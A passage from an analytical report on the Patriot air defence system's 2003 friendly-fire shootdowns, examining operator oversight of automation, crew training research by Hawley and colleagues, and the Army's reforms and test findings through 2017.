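The earlier arithmetic supports him. If a battery faces 100 real missiles and one friendly aircraft that looks like a missile, d has to exceed 100 × m for the veto to help, even if the two errors are equally bad. A crew that wrongly stops one in a hundred engagements of real missiles therefore gains nothing from its veto, even if it always spots the aircraft. Other missiles may also get through while the crew is checking. Bertuccelli gives a flight time of only three to four minutes for one of Iraq's shorter-range missiles.

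The Defense Science Board also accepted this argument. In a passage quoted by Bode and Watts, it described Patriot's largely automatic procedures and its operators' trust in the software as a design "that would be needed for heavy missile attacks". But the Army used these procedures in the 2003 war, when friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles.

If a crew cannot judge each shot, people have to exercise control earlier, when they test the system and decide where to use it. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, recommends that a person approve each action during testing, training and early service. The military might later move to supervision and then to greater autonomy. JAPCC also warns that training cannot make up for displays that obscure what the automation is doing or who is in control. A clearer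 display might have helped the director who ordered the launchers to ready without realising what mode the batteries were in.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for certification before the military awards a contract. Certification would establish where a system can be trusted and under what conditions it is most likely to fail. The paper also points out that Patriot and Aegis have for decades been able to fire without a person pulling the trigger, although the debate often treats autonomous weapons as a future problem.

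Certification would address the weakness that a veto leaves the crew to handle, but only if the military acted on the results. The Army had found Patriot's classification errors in its own tests and failed to act on those results. If a certificate had listed the errors without restricting how units used the system, the operators would have been in much the same position.

Hawley says current systems are in a "dangerous middle ground", too automated for people to supervise well but not reliable enough to work without them. The hardest battle for such a system is a mass missile attack with friendly aircraft in the same sky. Checking each track helps crews avoid shooting down those aircraft, but it also means they intercept fewer missiles. Commanders can reduce this problem by keeping friendly aircraft out of the sectors where batteries fire automatically, but they have to arrange this before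 the attack begins.

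## What the analysts said crew training would require

In October 2004 the laboratory's team told General Vane that Patriot needed crews with more expertise, but did not say how much more or how soldiers should acquire it. The officer who managed Patriot's requirements for the Army's training command suggested a follow-up on training, and Hawley and colleagues published one in March 2006. It covers only the air battle, which is the work of the people at the consoles in the battery and the battalion.

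In 2005, Hawley and colleagues had admitted that nobody understood very well what supervising an automated air defence system involved or how to train people for it. The 2006 report therefore combines firm advice on how to teach with a list of questions that still needed research.

### Time to qualify

People who knew Patriot gave varying estimates of how long the Army took to train a newcomer to qualify as a console operator. The researchers settled on about eight months for a tactical control officer and nine for a tactical control assistant. They then looked at two jobs they considered comparable.

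| Position | Time to qualify | How trainees spend it |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months | About 4 months of Patriot training, then as little as 4 in a unit |
| US Patriot control assistant | About 9 months | A 19-week course, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months | Five courses, with two periods of service in a unit |
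| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy, then 2 to 3 years as an apprentice |

More than half of the American assistant's course dealt with maintenance. That left about nine weeks to learn how to fight an air battle before the soldier joined a unit.

An Israeli operator started as an enlisted soldier with four months of training. The soldier then spent four months to a year as a junior assistant, observing in the Engagement Control Station under supervision and doing other work around the battery. A two-month course led to the senior grade. The Israelis chose the best of these sergeants as officer candidates and taught them for another seven months. New control officers then needed a further year in the unit, with a great deal of simulated practice, and two months of tactics before they could join a crew that responded to real alerts.

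Israeli officers kept taking practical exams after they qualified, and anyone who failed one came off alert duty automatically. Their training covered only the air battle. The battalion's tactical directors came from these crews, so they had already worked at a battery's consoles before taking six more weeks of training.

En route controllers direct aircraft flying between airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested candidates for aptitude before training them. At its academy, each student had about two instructors, one to coach and one to check particular skills. The new controller then went to a control centre as an apprentice and could not work alone until a mentor agreed. Controllers who moved to another centre had to repeat the on-the-job training there. The FAA had noticed that trainees who spent time in a centre before their formal training learned faster and failed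 less often.

Hawley and colleagues concluded that both organisations kept people in preparation more than three times as long as the US Army did. This is true of Patriot officers, but an Israeli assistant could reach the senior grade in ten months, about as fast as an American assistant could qualify. The more important difference is in how the crews were staffed. Israel's alert crews had three officers, each with at least 31 months of preparation, whereas the US Army could pair an officer who had eight months of preparation with an assistant who had nine.

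The researchers' comparison shows that the Army's schedule was unusually short for work of this kind. They did not claim that either organisation had found the right length, and they gave no error rates for either. How many mistakes a longer schedule would have prevented can't be determined from the comparison.

### The dispute over practice hours

To estimate how long training should take, Hawley and colleagues cited the psychologist Donald Norman, who held that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time effort, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000. The hours had to be deliberate practice, in which a learner works on particular skills under a coach who corrects mistakes. By the end of the report, Hawley and colleagues were calling the lower estimate a "5,000 hour rule" that the Army could not avoid.

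The researchers treated Israeli officers and controllers as models of good preparation, but neither can have had 5,000 hours of coached practice, so the comparison does not support a rule that strict. An Israeli officer's 31 months come to about 5,400 working hours at 40 hours a week, and the officer spent about half of that period serving in a unit. A controller who qualified in 28 months had worked about 4,900 hours in total.

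The 10,000-hour figure is associated with the psychologist Anders Ericsson, whose team studied violinists at a music academy in the early 1990s. By the age of 20, the best group had averaged more than 10,000 hours of practice and the least accomplished about 4,600. Ericsson later objected to how others interpreted this finding. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) wrote that there was no evidence for a magical number, and that winning an international piano competition took closer to 25,000 hours.

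Other psychologists doubted that practice mattered as much as Ericsson believed. Macnamara and two co-authors combined the results of 88 studies in *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (2014) to estimate how much of the variation in performance practice explained. They later corrected some of the figures. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives them as 14% overall, 24% in games and 1% in professions. The 2014 analysis also found that practice explained less of the variation in unpredictable activities. Its example was handling an aircraft emergency, which is closer to a Patriot crew's problem than playing the violin is.

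This finding does not rule out a benefit from longer training. Macnamara asked why some people perform better than others, while the Army needed to know whether more training would improve its operators as a group. If every operator in a battalion has had exactly eight months of practice, practice explains none of the differences between them, but another year might still make all of them better. Macnamara also left out experiments that compared trained people with untrained ones. The figure for professions rests on only seven results, from 321 people in jobs as different as flying military aircraft and selling insurance. Hambrick and colleagues accept that training is necessary and can improve a person's performance enormously.

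Ericsson and Harwell reanalysed the studies, keeping only those that met stricter criteria for practice and for measuring performance. Practice then explained 29% of the variation, or 61% after they adjusted for measurement error. Hambrick and colleagues object that Ericsson kept changing the definition of deliberate practice and excluded studies he had once cited in its favour. The dispute continues, but according to *Deliberate practice in the age of artificial intelligence*, a more measured view had replaced the absolute claims by 2026. *A theory of the skill-performance relationship* criticises the methods behind the 1% figure but also argues that practice achieves little without ability. If so, the FAA's aptitude tests, as well as its long apprenticeship, may have contributed to its results.

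Even so, 5,000 hours doesn't work as a general rule. In one study, chess players needed anywhere from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice to reach master level. If Patriot operators differed even a fraction as much, any fixed period would be too short for some and longer than necessary for others. Hawley and colleagues make this point themselves when they argue that trainees should finish once they reach a standard. This is the stronger part of their case, and it doesn't depend on a number of hours.

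### What was wrong with the training itself

More months of the same instruction would not have helped much. Hawley and colleagues listed eight training faults, which they called "Training Demons" and said they had seen routinely in air defence and elsewhere in the Army. They did not say how many units or courses they had observed, so the list is expert testimony, not a survey, but it is consistent with the Army board's complaint about rote drills.

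The first problem was that the Army often did not know what it needed to teach. Good training begins with a job and task analysis, which studies what a competent person does in the job, including the mental work. These studies are expensive, so people are tempted to update an old task list instead. The researchers thought this was especially risky for Patriot, which the Army had built to shoot down aircraft and then used against ballistic missiles. A list from the early years would have been little help to a crew deciding whether an apparent missile was really an aircraft.

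Without a proper analysis, instructors tended to teach about the job instead of how to do it. Courses also had fixed lengths, and everyone moved through them at the same pace. Some trainees therefore finished without the skills they needed, and their units discovered this later.

Once in a unit, soldiers trained in simulated battles, but the researchers thought much of this was free play, in which crews fought through scenarios without an expert watching closely or stopping to correct their mistakes. Free play gives soldiers time at the console and can feel like hard training, but a crew that keeps repeating an error without correction may only learn to make it faster.

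At the time, the Army judged trainees against lists of separate tasks, each with its own standard. That works for moving a battery or setting up its equipment, where the steps come in a known order. In an air battle, the next step depends on what has just happened, and two crews can reach a good decision in different ways. The researchers wrote that a trainee could pass every item and still be "clueless" about the battle as a whole. They wanted standards for the whole job, or at least for substantial parts of it.

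Feedback was also weak. Trainees needed someone who could do the job well to explain why a decision was good or bad. The remaining faults were a fondness for expensive simulators and training fads, and a belief that anyone who has done a job can teach it.

Automation makes all this harder. An operator learns to judge tracks by seeing many of them and noticing which signs go together, but the computer filters out much of that information before it reaches the screen. Hawley and colleagues cited the psychologist Gary Klein's warning that such technology can stop beginners from ever becoming experts, because they get used to waiting for the machine's answer. In 2005 the team advised that operators learn the manual work first. A year later it listed this as a research question, asking whether people could master the job by practising only on automated equipment.

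### A false track in an exercise

The researchers wrote that for a job like this, "the scenario is the curriculum". They adapted a cycle for building exercises from earlier work on training teams. They did not work through a Patriot example, but the loss of the Tornado suggests one.

The job analysis would show that a crew must sometimes decide whether a track displayed as an anti-radiation missile really is one. The skills include reading the track's speed and altitude, knowing how the enemy's real missiles fly, and getting information from a neighbouring battery when the link to the battalion is poor. The designer then uses these skills to write a learning objective, such as deciding within a minute whether to fire and explaining why.

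The next step is to write a scenario that requires the crew to use the skill. For example, several friendly jets return from a mission, and one with a dead transponder begins descending towards the battery. The computer classifies it as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew has not been told to expect this. In other versions the missile is real, because a crew that meets only false tracks will learn to hold fire every time.

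The designer also decides beforehand what to measure. An observer can record whether the assistant called up the track's speed, whether the officer contacted the other battery, and whether they fired. The standard might require a crew to stop most of the false engagements in a set of such exercises while still engaging nearly all of the real missiles.

If the crew fires at the jet, the instructor has to find out why before correcting anything. If nobody looked at the speed, the crew needs a better routine. If the assistant looked but didn't know how fast an anti-radiation missile flies, the assistant needs to be taught that. If the assistant had doubts and kept quiet, the problem is how the two crew members work together. The instructor couldn't tell these mistakes apart from a log that records only "friendly aircraft engaged".

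Hawley and colleagues wanted the discussion after an exercise, which the Army calls an after-action review, to happen immediately and to change how the crew thought about the decision. The crew would then need a chance to try again with a different script. The analysts estimated that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start playing to win the exercise.

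### Training for a computer that is sometimes wrong

The researchers wanted crews to adjust their trust in the computer to the situation, rather than trust it blindly or distrust it altogether. Crews would rely on it where it had performed well and check its output more closely where it had a record of errors. For example, an operator might accept a ballistic missile classification for an object falling steeply at great speed, but question an anti-radiation missile symbol on a route that friendly jets use to return home.

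Crews need to know how reliable the system is, what causes its errors and the conditions in which they occur. Hawley and colleagues called on developers and users to be "brutally honest" about reliability. They wanted testers to push Patriot until it failed, find out why, and pass the results to commanders and crews, who would train in the conditions that produced the failures.

This advice fits the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 one. The Army's tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile, so instructors could have taught crews when to suspect that error. Nobody had yet explained the false tracks in Kuwait, however, so a battalion could warn its crews about the fault but could not tell them which symbols to trust.

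The researchers wrote that it was "not clear that even well prepared operator-controllers" could make the judgements that this kind of trust requires, and they called for much more research. They suggested starting with the lens model, a method that compares the cues a person relies on with the cues that predict the right answer. In a Patriot simulator, it might show that operators give great weight to a missing friend-or-foe reply and too little to speed.

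If even well-prepared operators can't reliably tell a bad recommendation from a good one, Ding's case for preferring to repair the software is much stronger.

### How unreliable is too unreliable

Hawley and colleagues also reported that an aid which is right less than 75% of the time is worse than no automation. They quoted a description of its users as holding a "concrete life preserver". The 75% figure came from a draft of a study in which pilots flew a simulated drone, later published as *Workload and Automation Reliability in Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder, 2006).

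Later work lowered the threshold and made it less certain. Wickens and Dixon reviewed earlier experiments in 2007 and put the break-even point at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the analysis for the FAA in *Separation Management* (2012), using a partly different set of studies and a better statistical method. They measured how much each aid helped or harmed performance, whereas the earlier review had scored only whether the effect was statistically significant. They estimated the break-even point at 65%, with a wider interval from 39% to 72%.

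Even that range may make the threshold look more certain than it is. Only two of the 12 studies that Rein and colleagues analysed found that an aid made people perform worse, and both came from one research group using very similar tasks. Without those two, there would be no break-even point to calculate. Wickens and Dixon were in that group, so the drone study behind the 75% figure was hardly independent evidence.

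The kind of error also matters. In one experiment in the analysis, students in a flight simulator used aids that were right 60% of the time. Their performance fell sharply when the aid gave false alarms. When the aid missed real problems, one measure of performance got worse and another got slightly better. Patriot's fatal errors in 2003 were false alarms, so the system's overall reliability would be a poor guide to the harm those errors could do.

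Patriot's reliability is also hard to determine. It was above 99.9% if every coalition sortie it did not engage counts as correct, 82% if only the engagements count, and perhaps below 50% for the missile symbols on the screens in Kuwait. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with software that warns air traffic controllers of possible collisions. The software passed their threshold when they counted all the times it correctly gave no warning, but failed when they counted none of them.

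The threshold also applies only to tasks that people could do unaided. Both reviews included only experiments in which participants could see all the information the aid used, and compared their results with and without the aid. Working without the computer may be a real alternative against aircraft, but not against ballistic missiles, which a Patriot crew can't shoot down by hand. The 75% figure is therefore no basis for deciding whether to use Patriot's automation, though the same research supports the advice to warn operators about a system's particular weaknesses.

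### Preparing for the next surprise

The researchers thought that replaying the anomalies of 2003 was not enough, partly because an anomaly becomes another drill if instructors repeat it often enough. A crew learns that a descending jet with no transponder may appear as an anti-radiation missile, and then treats the fault as solved.

Hawley and colleagues distinguished two kinds of expertise. Routine expertise is skill in normal operations, when the equipment works as it should. Adaptive expertise is the ability to handle situations that drills have not covered, and they thought soldiers could build it only on a sound grasp of the routine. They accepted crew drills for some jobs but considered them the wrong way to teach the air battle.

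The analysts drew on work by Klein and Linda Pierce, who blamed ordinary military training for producing crews that cannot adapt. Crews master a routine, score well on it and come to think of themselves as experts. Instructors add to the problem when they lead trainees through easy steps and shield them from mistakes. Klein and Pierce argued that advanced exercises should let people fail, and that crews should rehearse past failures and try to imagine new ones. They believed that most crews could become adaptive but that most would not, because it takes long practice and reflection.

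The crew also has to work as a unit. Airlines had developed crew resource management training, which teaches people in a cockpit to use all available resources, including each other. The FAA used its principles with air traffic controllers. In a Patriot cabin, an assistant who notices that a supposed missile is flying at the speed of a jet has to speak up, and the officer has to listen. The researchers thought crews needed time together to learn this after each member had become competent alone. Leaders had to form them into a team and help it learn from its own performance.

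The Navy spent more than ten years on research after the *Vincennes* disaster, which gave Hawley and colleagues a precedent for training in teamwork and ambiguous decisions. Much of their advice on scenarios, leaders and instructors came from a 1998 book on training people to make decisions under stress. But they cited no measurements of how much the Navy's crews improved, so the precedent is stronger evidence that another service had diagnosed the same problem than that the remedy worked.

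They also wanted units to behave differently between battles. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe had studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as nuclear submarines, aircraft carrier decks and air traffic control, which do dangerous and unpredictable work with very few accidents. Such organisations treat near misses as warnings and distrust simple explanations. Their leaders pay attention to what happens on the front line, expect errors and train people to recover from them, and let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank.

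In 2003, a Patriot battery in Jordan saw false missiles, but the news did not reach the units in Kuwait. Passing such news between units would have required no new software and little extra training time.

Other habits may be harder to copy. A controller guides aircraft on every shift and soon finds out when a decision was poor, but a Patriot crew may go years without a real engagement, so nearly all its feedback has to come from exercises. The researchers conceded that constant wariness is difficult to maintain, and that some of these organisations had built separate cultures that put them at odds with their parent institutions.

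### A career at the console

Some of this learning takes longer than any course. In Norman's account, people first accumulate facts, then turn them into skill through coached practice, and finally reorganise what they know by studying the subject in depth and comparing it with related subjects. The Army could arrange the first two stages in schools and units, but the third requires a soldier who wants to study air defence and stays in the job long enough to benefit.

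Hawley and colleagues thought a Patriot operator's job was at least as demanding as a pilot's, and they wanted the Army to develop operators in much the same way as its warrant-officer pilots. Many Army pilots are warrant officers, technical specialists who keep flying throughout their careers while commissioned officers move on to staff work and command. The Army selects these warrant officers carefully and treats them with respect. A colleague told the researchers that instructors reportedly expected more of warrant-officer students than of commissioned ones. This is hearsay, but it fits the idea that a long career at the controls justifies a higher standard.

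A specialist track would also help with the shortage of instructors, because trainees need to learn from experts and an army that keeps reassigning its operators produces few of them. The analysts did not draft a career plan, estimate its cost or say how many specialists Patriot would need.

Units would be affected first, because trainees would remain apprentices for much longer and a battalion with the same number of soldiers could report fewer crews as qualified. The researchers said the way units counted qualified crews would have to change, and they were not certain the Army's personnel system could accommodate the change.

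## What the Army accepted and what it left undone, 2004 to 2017

By September 2003, months before the laboratory began its study, some people in Army air defence had conceded that training was part of the problem. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper on how air and missile defence units had performed, praised the soldiers and their equipment but said that poor training and poor links between systems might have contributed to the friendly-fire incidents. General Vane asked for the study in 2004, and after the team briefed him that October, the Army kept asking for more.

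The officer who managed Patriot's requirements wanted two more reports, one on design and one on training, to show the air defence branch "what right looks like". When Vane moved to another post, the team briefed his successor at Fort Bliss, Robert Lennox. Hawley recounts that Lennox formally asked the team to stay for at least another year and help carry out some of its proposals. The work lasted five years.

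The Army board's investigators were also receptive. Hawley gave the senior officer who had led the inquiry a copy of his unpublished 1992 paper. A few days later he saw it on the desk of a senior warrant officer, one of the investigation's lead technical specialists. The warrant officer asked whether Hawley had really written it in 1992. Hawley said he had, and the warrant officer replied that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

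Hawley is the only source for this conversation, and the warrant officer's praise was too broad. Automation researchers could predict that crews would trust a computer too much or forget which mode it was in, but they could not predict radar interference or a battery whose communications equipment was still in transit. Hawley himself thinks his field is good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make but very weak at predicting when or how often.

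### More control over the launch

The team's first recommendation was to give operators real oversight of the system, and the Army changed equipment and procedures in response. The clearest example is a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley described in the Armed Forces Journal. When it is on, Patriot cannot engage a track until an operator explicitly consents. Units therefore no longer had to keep their launchers on standby to prevent automatic firing.

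Weapon Safe would probably have saved the F/A-18, because the tactical director could have ordered the launchers to ready, as he intended, without releasing any missiles. Weapon Safe would not have saved the Tornado if that battery was in semi-automatic mode, as Scharre reports, because its crew had already given consent. On Sheridan's scale, Weapon Safe moves Patriot from level 6 back to level 5, where a crew can still approve whatever the computer recommends.

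The Army also tested a change in who decides to fire. It added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion's command post, similar in concept to the room from which a Navy crew fights an Aegis cruiser. Its staff would take over control of firing, which the battery's and battalion's cabins normally handled together, if the Army could show that the centre gave them a better picture of the battle and that they could still decide quickly enough. Hawley saw this as an implicit admission that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement by themselves. In his later accounts, he wrote more generally that the Army had added oversight to Patriot's "kill chain", the people and equipment involved in a decision to fire. It is unclear how much of the tested design reached ordinary units. The Air Force, which had withdrawn the batteries' authority to fire in self-defence after the second shootdown,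 still had to approve every Patriot shot in 2017.

Developers also wrote Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a major software update that the Army began testing in 2006, to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. By 2016 the Army was testing PDB-8, which was supposed to reduce false tracks and improve friend-or-foe identification. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office reviews the services' weapon tests, reported on the first results that year. DOT&E found that in ground tests with mostly simulated targets, Patriot did not always classify targets properly and sometimes chose the wrong type of interceptor for an aircraft. The new friend-or-foe functions also performed worse than the old ones in some respects, and the Army revised the software again. DOT&E did not publish the number of classification errors or say whether any involved friendly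 aircraft, but its findings show that crews still had reason to check the computer's output.

### What the Army added to its training

In Hawley's view, perhaps the most important change after 2003 was that the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training. They also encouraged trainees to query the system about doubtful tracks, and showed them how, so they could confirm or reject its classification. A crew with that habit might look up a supposed missile's speed before firing, as Alpha Battery's officers apparently did near Karbala.

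Hawley is the only source for these changes, and he does not say how many units made them or how much time they spent on the new exercises. But he had criticised the Army's training for years and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its progress.

He also thought the changes were too small, since instructors had mostly added new material to an old curriculum. His team had warned in 2006 that if crews rehearsed the 2003 incidents often enough, the incidents could become one more drill.

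The team had tried to demonstrate a different approach to training. Patriot crews could practise on their own consoles, using simulations built into the system, and then go to a special facility to train with the other headquarters involved in an air battle. Staff at the facility often told the researchers that crews arrived unprepared and needed remedial lessons first. So the team and the air defence school demonstrated an intermediate stage, with separate training consoles, new lessons and expert soldiers who coached the trainees through deliberate practice.

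The trainees came from a working Patriot unit, the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery. *Reconfigurable tactical operations simulator (RTOS) operational demonstration in 5-52 Air Defense Artillery* (2007), which Hawley wrote with three others, covers the demonstration in that unit. In the Armed Forces Journal, Hawley described the results as positive, both for how well the training worked and how participants received it. He was reporting on his own team's project, and the article gives no scores.

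The Army adopted the equipment, and units could now obtain stand-alone trainers. According to the U.S. Army's later account, *3-6th ADA hosts first Patriot planners course at Sill*, a table-top simulator became the Patriot force's primary training device, with more than 140 in use. But the Army did little to follow up on coached practice, which the team considered the most important part of the reform. A battalion could therefore have good simulators and still use them for the unsupervised free play that the researchers had criticised.

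The length of training also changed little. In 2006 the course for enlisted fire control operators lasted 19 weeks, and the U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019) gives almost 20. This supports Hawley's statement that the Army had not lengthened training substantially, at least for an assistant's schooling. His statement is the main evidence for officers and for training inside units.

### The advanced courses

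The Army created one demanding course because of the shootdowns. In *Patriot Missile Top Gun Course celebrates 10th year* (Crawley, 2014), an article from the Army post that then housed the air defence school, the course manager said investigators had found that operators needed to understand their weapon better and officers needed to plan Patriot's defences better.

Students spend six weeks on subjects that range from radar theory to joint operations, and they need at least 90% on every written test. In the fifth week they design a missile defence for a real region. Each student then defends the plan before a panel of experts for two to four hours, and the examiners sometimes steer students away from their prepared briefing to see whether they understand it. This exercise requires something close to the critical thinking that the Army board had found missing from crew training. In 2014 only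 47% of students graduated.

However, the course reached few people. The Army reserved it for the most accomplished 1% of its air defenders, mainly lieutenants, captains and warrant officers. Five of the nine students in the seventeenth class graduated in December 2014. If earlier classes were similar, the course had produced about 85 graduates in ten years.

The Top Gun course also taught a different job from the one that had gone wrong in 2003. Fort Sill's *ADA Patriot Top Gun Course* notes that experience in Iraq had shown a need for better air battle management, but says that Top Gun is "not an air battle management course". Graduates learn where to put batteries and how to organise a defence, and the Army expects them to pass this on to their units. A tactical director who has taken the course should understand the system better, but the course does not provide weeks of practice at judging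 doubtful tracks.

The Patriot Master Gunner Course comes closer to what the researchers wanted. The ten-week course teaches soldiers to train and certify crews, and the U.S. Army's *69th ADA prepares Soldiers for Patriot Master Gunner Class* reports that about nine in fourteen pass. Graduates could ease the shortage of qualified instructors that Hawley's team described. Their effect on crews would depend on whether the certification they administer tests judgement or only drills.

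### Four tests with much the same result

DOT&E's annual reports are the best outside check on Hawley's account of training. The office assessed Patriot's operators in the operational tests of four software versions:

| Software | Operational test | DOT&E's finding about operators |
|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | 2006 to 2007 | Some tasks required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided |
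| PDB-6.5 | November 2009 to July 2010 | The system's complexity had exceeded operators' capabilities and training |
| PDB-7 | May 2012 to January 2013 | Training was inadequate for complex engagements |
| PDB-8 | September 2016 to November 2017 | Training was still inadequate for complex engagements |

In the *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, its report for 2007, DOT&E also noted that in the first test Patriot exchanged information with other air defence systems much better than it had in 2002. But the same software increased some operators' workload. After the second test, DOT&E advised the Army to improve training to give operators the expertise the new version demanded. That advice was still open when DOT&E reported at the end of 2017, eleven months after Hawley published *Patriot Wars*.

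These findings support his view that the system was becoming more complex faster than the Army was preparing people to use it. They are less informative about friendly fire, because the office's public reports do not define a complex engagement, count the operators' errors or mention crews firing at friendly aircraft. The office kept some of Patriot's other shortcomings classified.

The evidence for the claim that crews repeated the errors of 2003 comes from Hawley himself. His team helped evaluate the PDB-6 test, and he wrote that friendly-fire engagements like those in Iraq were "still all-too-frequent" in it, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network connections. In 2017 he said that such incidents still happened in operational tests, particularly when events went off script and operators met situations they had not trained for. He gave no numbers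 either time. Because lost tracks and broken connections are technical faults, better training alone could not have prevented every one of these incidents.

Hawley's team watched the PDB-6 test unit prepare from the autumn of 2005 and became alarmed because the soldiers were completing their training events without reaching the required performance. When a poorly prepared crew makes a mistake in a test, evaluators cannot easily tell whether the crew, the training or the equipment is to blame. Test planners also often rewrote events to suit what the crews could manage, which may have hidden weaknesses that would have appeared in a less predictable battle.

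The PDB-7 test had similar problems. According to DOT&E, the Army transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy, leaving inexperienced soldiers for the test. The Army had also not tested its operating procedures thoroughly beforehand, and its procedures for some threats made Patriot perform worse. DOT&E asked for future test units with a more typical mix of skill, so the results of 2012 and 2013 may make the force look worse than it was. But the Army staffed its combat units through the same personnel system, and a real crew could also lose its best operator shortly before a crisis.

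### Why training changed so little

The way the Army handles test results helps explain why it changed the equipment more readily than the training. When a test exposes a fault in equipment, the manager responsible must write a "get well" plan before the Army will release the system to units, and the Army's independent evaluator monitors progress. The training command was responsible for faults in school training, and the large operational commands for faults in unit training. After the PDB-6 test, the evaluator concluded that it had no authority to make these commands produce a plan. It could inform them of the problem, but they did not have to reply.

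Hawley says his team came under "enormous pressure" to support the release of PDB-6 on the promise that someone would fix the remaining problems later. The formal request for release mostly ignored the operators' difficulties. He acknowledges that his team's warnings led to some work on a training remedy at the air defence school, but the software's release did not depend on it.

Equipment faults could also persist despite these rules. In 2005, DOT&E recommended that the Army test Patriot in large exercises with many types of friendly and coalition aircraft, the conditions in which a friendly-fire shootdown is most likely. That recommendation was still open in 2017. A flight test against an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for, was also still outstanding. The Army had scheduled one for December 2007, but by 2016 had postponed it until 2021 because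 no suitable target was available. By the end of 2017, the Army had satisfied DOT&E on 15 of 25 earlier recommendations, so the neglect of training was part of a wider backlog.

Personnel rules were probably the hardest obstacle. The Army routinely moves people between posts, which conflicts with longer training. Suppose an officer spends four months at school and then three years with a Patriot battalion. If the officer qualifies after four months in the unit, as the quickest American officers did, the battalion has a qualified controller for 32 months. If qualifying takes 31 months including school, as it did in Israel, it has one for only nine months. The battalion would then need more than three times as many officers to keep the same number qualified, unless the Army let each one stay much longer.

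This is why Hawley argued in the Armed Forces Journal that the Army had to reform training and personnel practices together. That was a lot to ask of an army at war. Commanders had good reason for sending experienced operators to deploying units, since those crews might face real missiles. Keeping officers at the consoles for years could also harm their careers, because the Army expects them to move on to staff work and command.

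Money also mattered, although Hawley does not estimate what his proposals would have cost. He lists separate budgets and protective bureaucracies among the obstacles. A simulator is easy to budget for, whereas coaching takes expert soldiers away from other duties for as long as the training continues. In 2006 Hawley and colleagues had also identified the trainees' own motivation as an obstacle, which money could not remove. Adaptive expertise requires years of effort and study, and some soldiers may not want to make a profession of air defence.

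The need to stop ballistic missiles limited the other reforms. Each added check takes up some of the seconds a crew has before it must launch an interceptor. Hawley thought that waiting for Air Force approval was often impractical against ballistic missiles, and that this restriction had in effect removed Patriot from combat in 2003. Commanders who kept automatic mode available were responding to a real danger. The need for speed is a weaker reason for leaving training unchanged, because a crew with only seconds to decide has no time to work out what an experienced operator would recognise at once.

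Many people accepted the team's diagnosis, and Hawley does not record anyone in the Army arguing that the team was wrong about expertise. The Army adopted the parts of the remedy that fitted its existing procedures. A 2003 Defense Science Board report had predicted that the military would be slow to reform its training because the bureaucracy would not allow it. By 2011 Hawley thought this prediction summed up his team's experience.

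### Hawley's growing pessimism

In their 2005 and 2006 reports, Hawley and his colleagues described the dangers of supervising an automated system. They argued that better design and training could reduce these dangers but never remove them.

By 2007, Hawley was finding the obstacles higher in the organisation. His review of twenty years of human-factors work on Patriot used the engineer Kim Vicente's ladder of concerns. The lowest rung covers physical matters such as the size and shape of controls. The rungs above it cover, in order, what operators need to know, how a crew divides its work, the organisation's culture and staffing, and policy and budgets. Problems get harder further up the ladder, and Hawley labelled the top "Very Hard/Impossible". His specialists could redesign a display, but they could only advise the people who controlled assignments and money.

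Still, he insisted that the situation was not all bad. He expected the Army to revise its training to favour deliberate practice and active thinking over crew drills, and he was drafting another report, subtitled "A case study in constructive change". *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*, a journal article on the project, also focuses on three years of work to carry out and evaluate some of the fixes.

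That expectation had faded by 2011. Hawley reported in the Armed Forces Journal, as a "mild surprise" from the design work, that each improvement to the controls changed how crews used the system and so created more to teach. The Army was buying better equipment for soldiers it had not prepared to use it. He wanted developers to test and cost a weapon together with its crew and its organisation, so that the Army would know what the expertise would cost before committing itself.

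Hawley then began to treat Patriot as a warning for other systems. *Human Performance Challenges for the Future Force* (Mares and Hawley 2018), a chapter first published in 2012, uses Patriot to examine how growing complexity affects a system's users and sets out four challenges for developers. In 2014, Hawley and two researchers on human-machine systems, Hoffman and Bradshaw, published an article in the computing journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems* on the human consequences of "myths of automation". Hawley later described one such myth as the belief that a more automated system needs people with less expertise.

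*Patriot Wars* is the bleakest of these works. Hawley published it in 2017 with a statement that the views were his own, not the Army's. He wrote that he had become less optimistic about using automated weapons safely. Mistakes like those of 2003 would "always be a possibility", and he called them normal accidents, the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for inevitable failures in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways. He judged that Patriot units still did not qualify as high-reliability organisations, and he saw developers of Patriot's successors following the same waterfall process that Ding later criticised.

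His pessimism came partly from disappointment with the Army, which had seen the evidence and left the training largely as it was, and partly from doubt that any crew could reliably supervise such a system, however well trained. The record from 2004 to 2017 gives good reason for the disappointment. It offers much less support for the doubt, because the Army never gave its crews the years of coached practice that his team had recommended, so nobody could observe how they would have performed with it.

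Hawley still considered automation necessary against a mass missile attack. He wanted crews to learn from experience when to trust the system, and to build their skill on "tough cases". He also wanted developers to keep revising a system as they learned how people used it. He judged that by 2017 the Army had partly corrected its training but still had "a long way to go".

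## What Patriot crews and trainers said later, and crew preparation up to 2026

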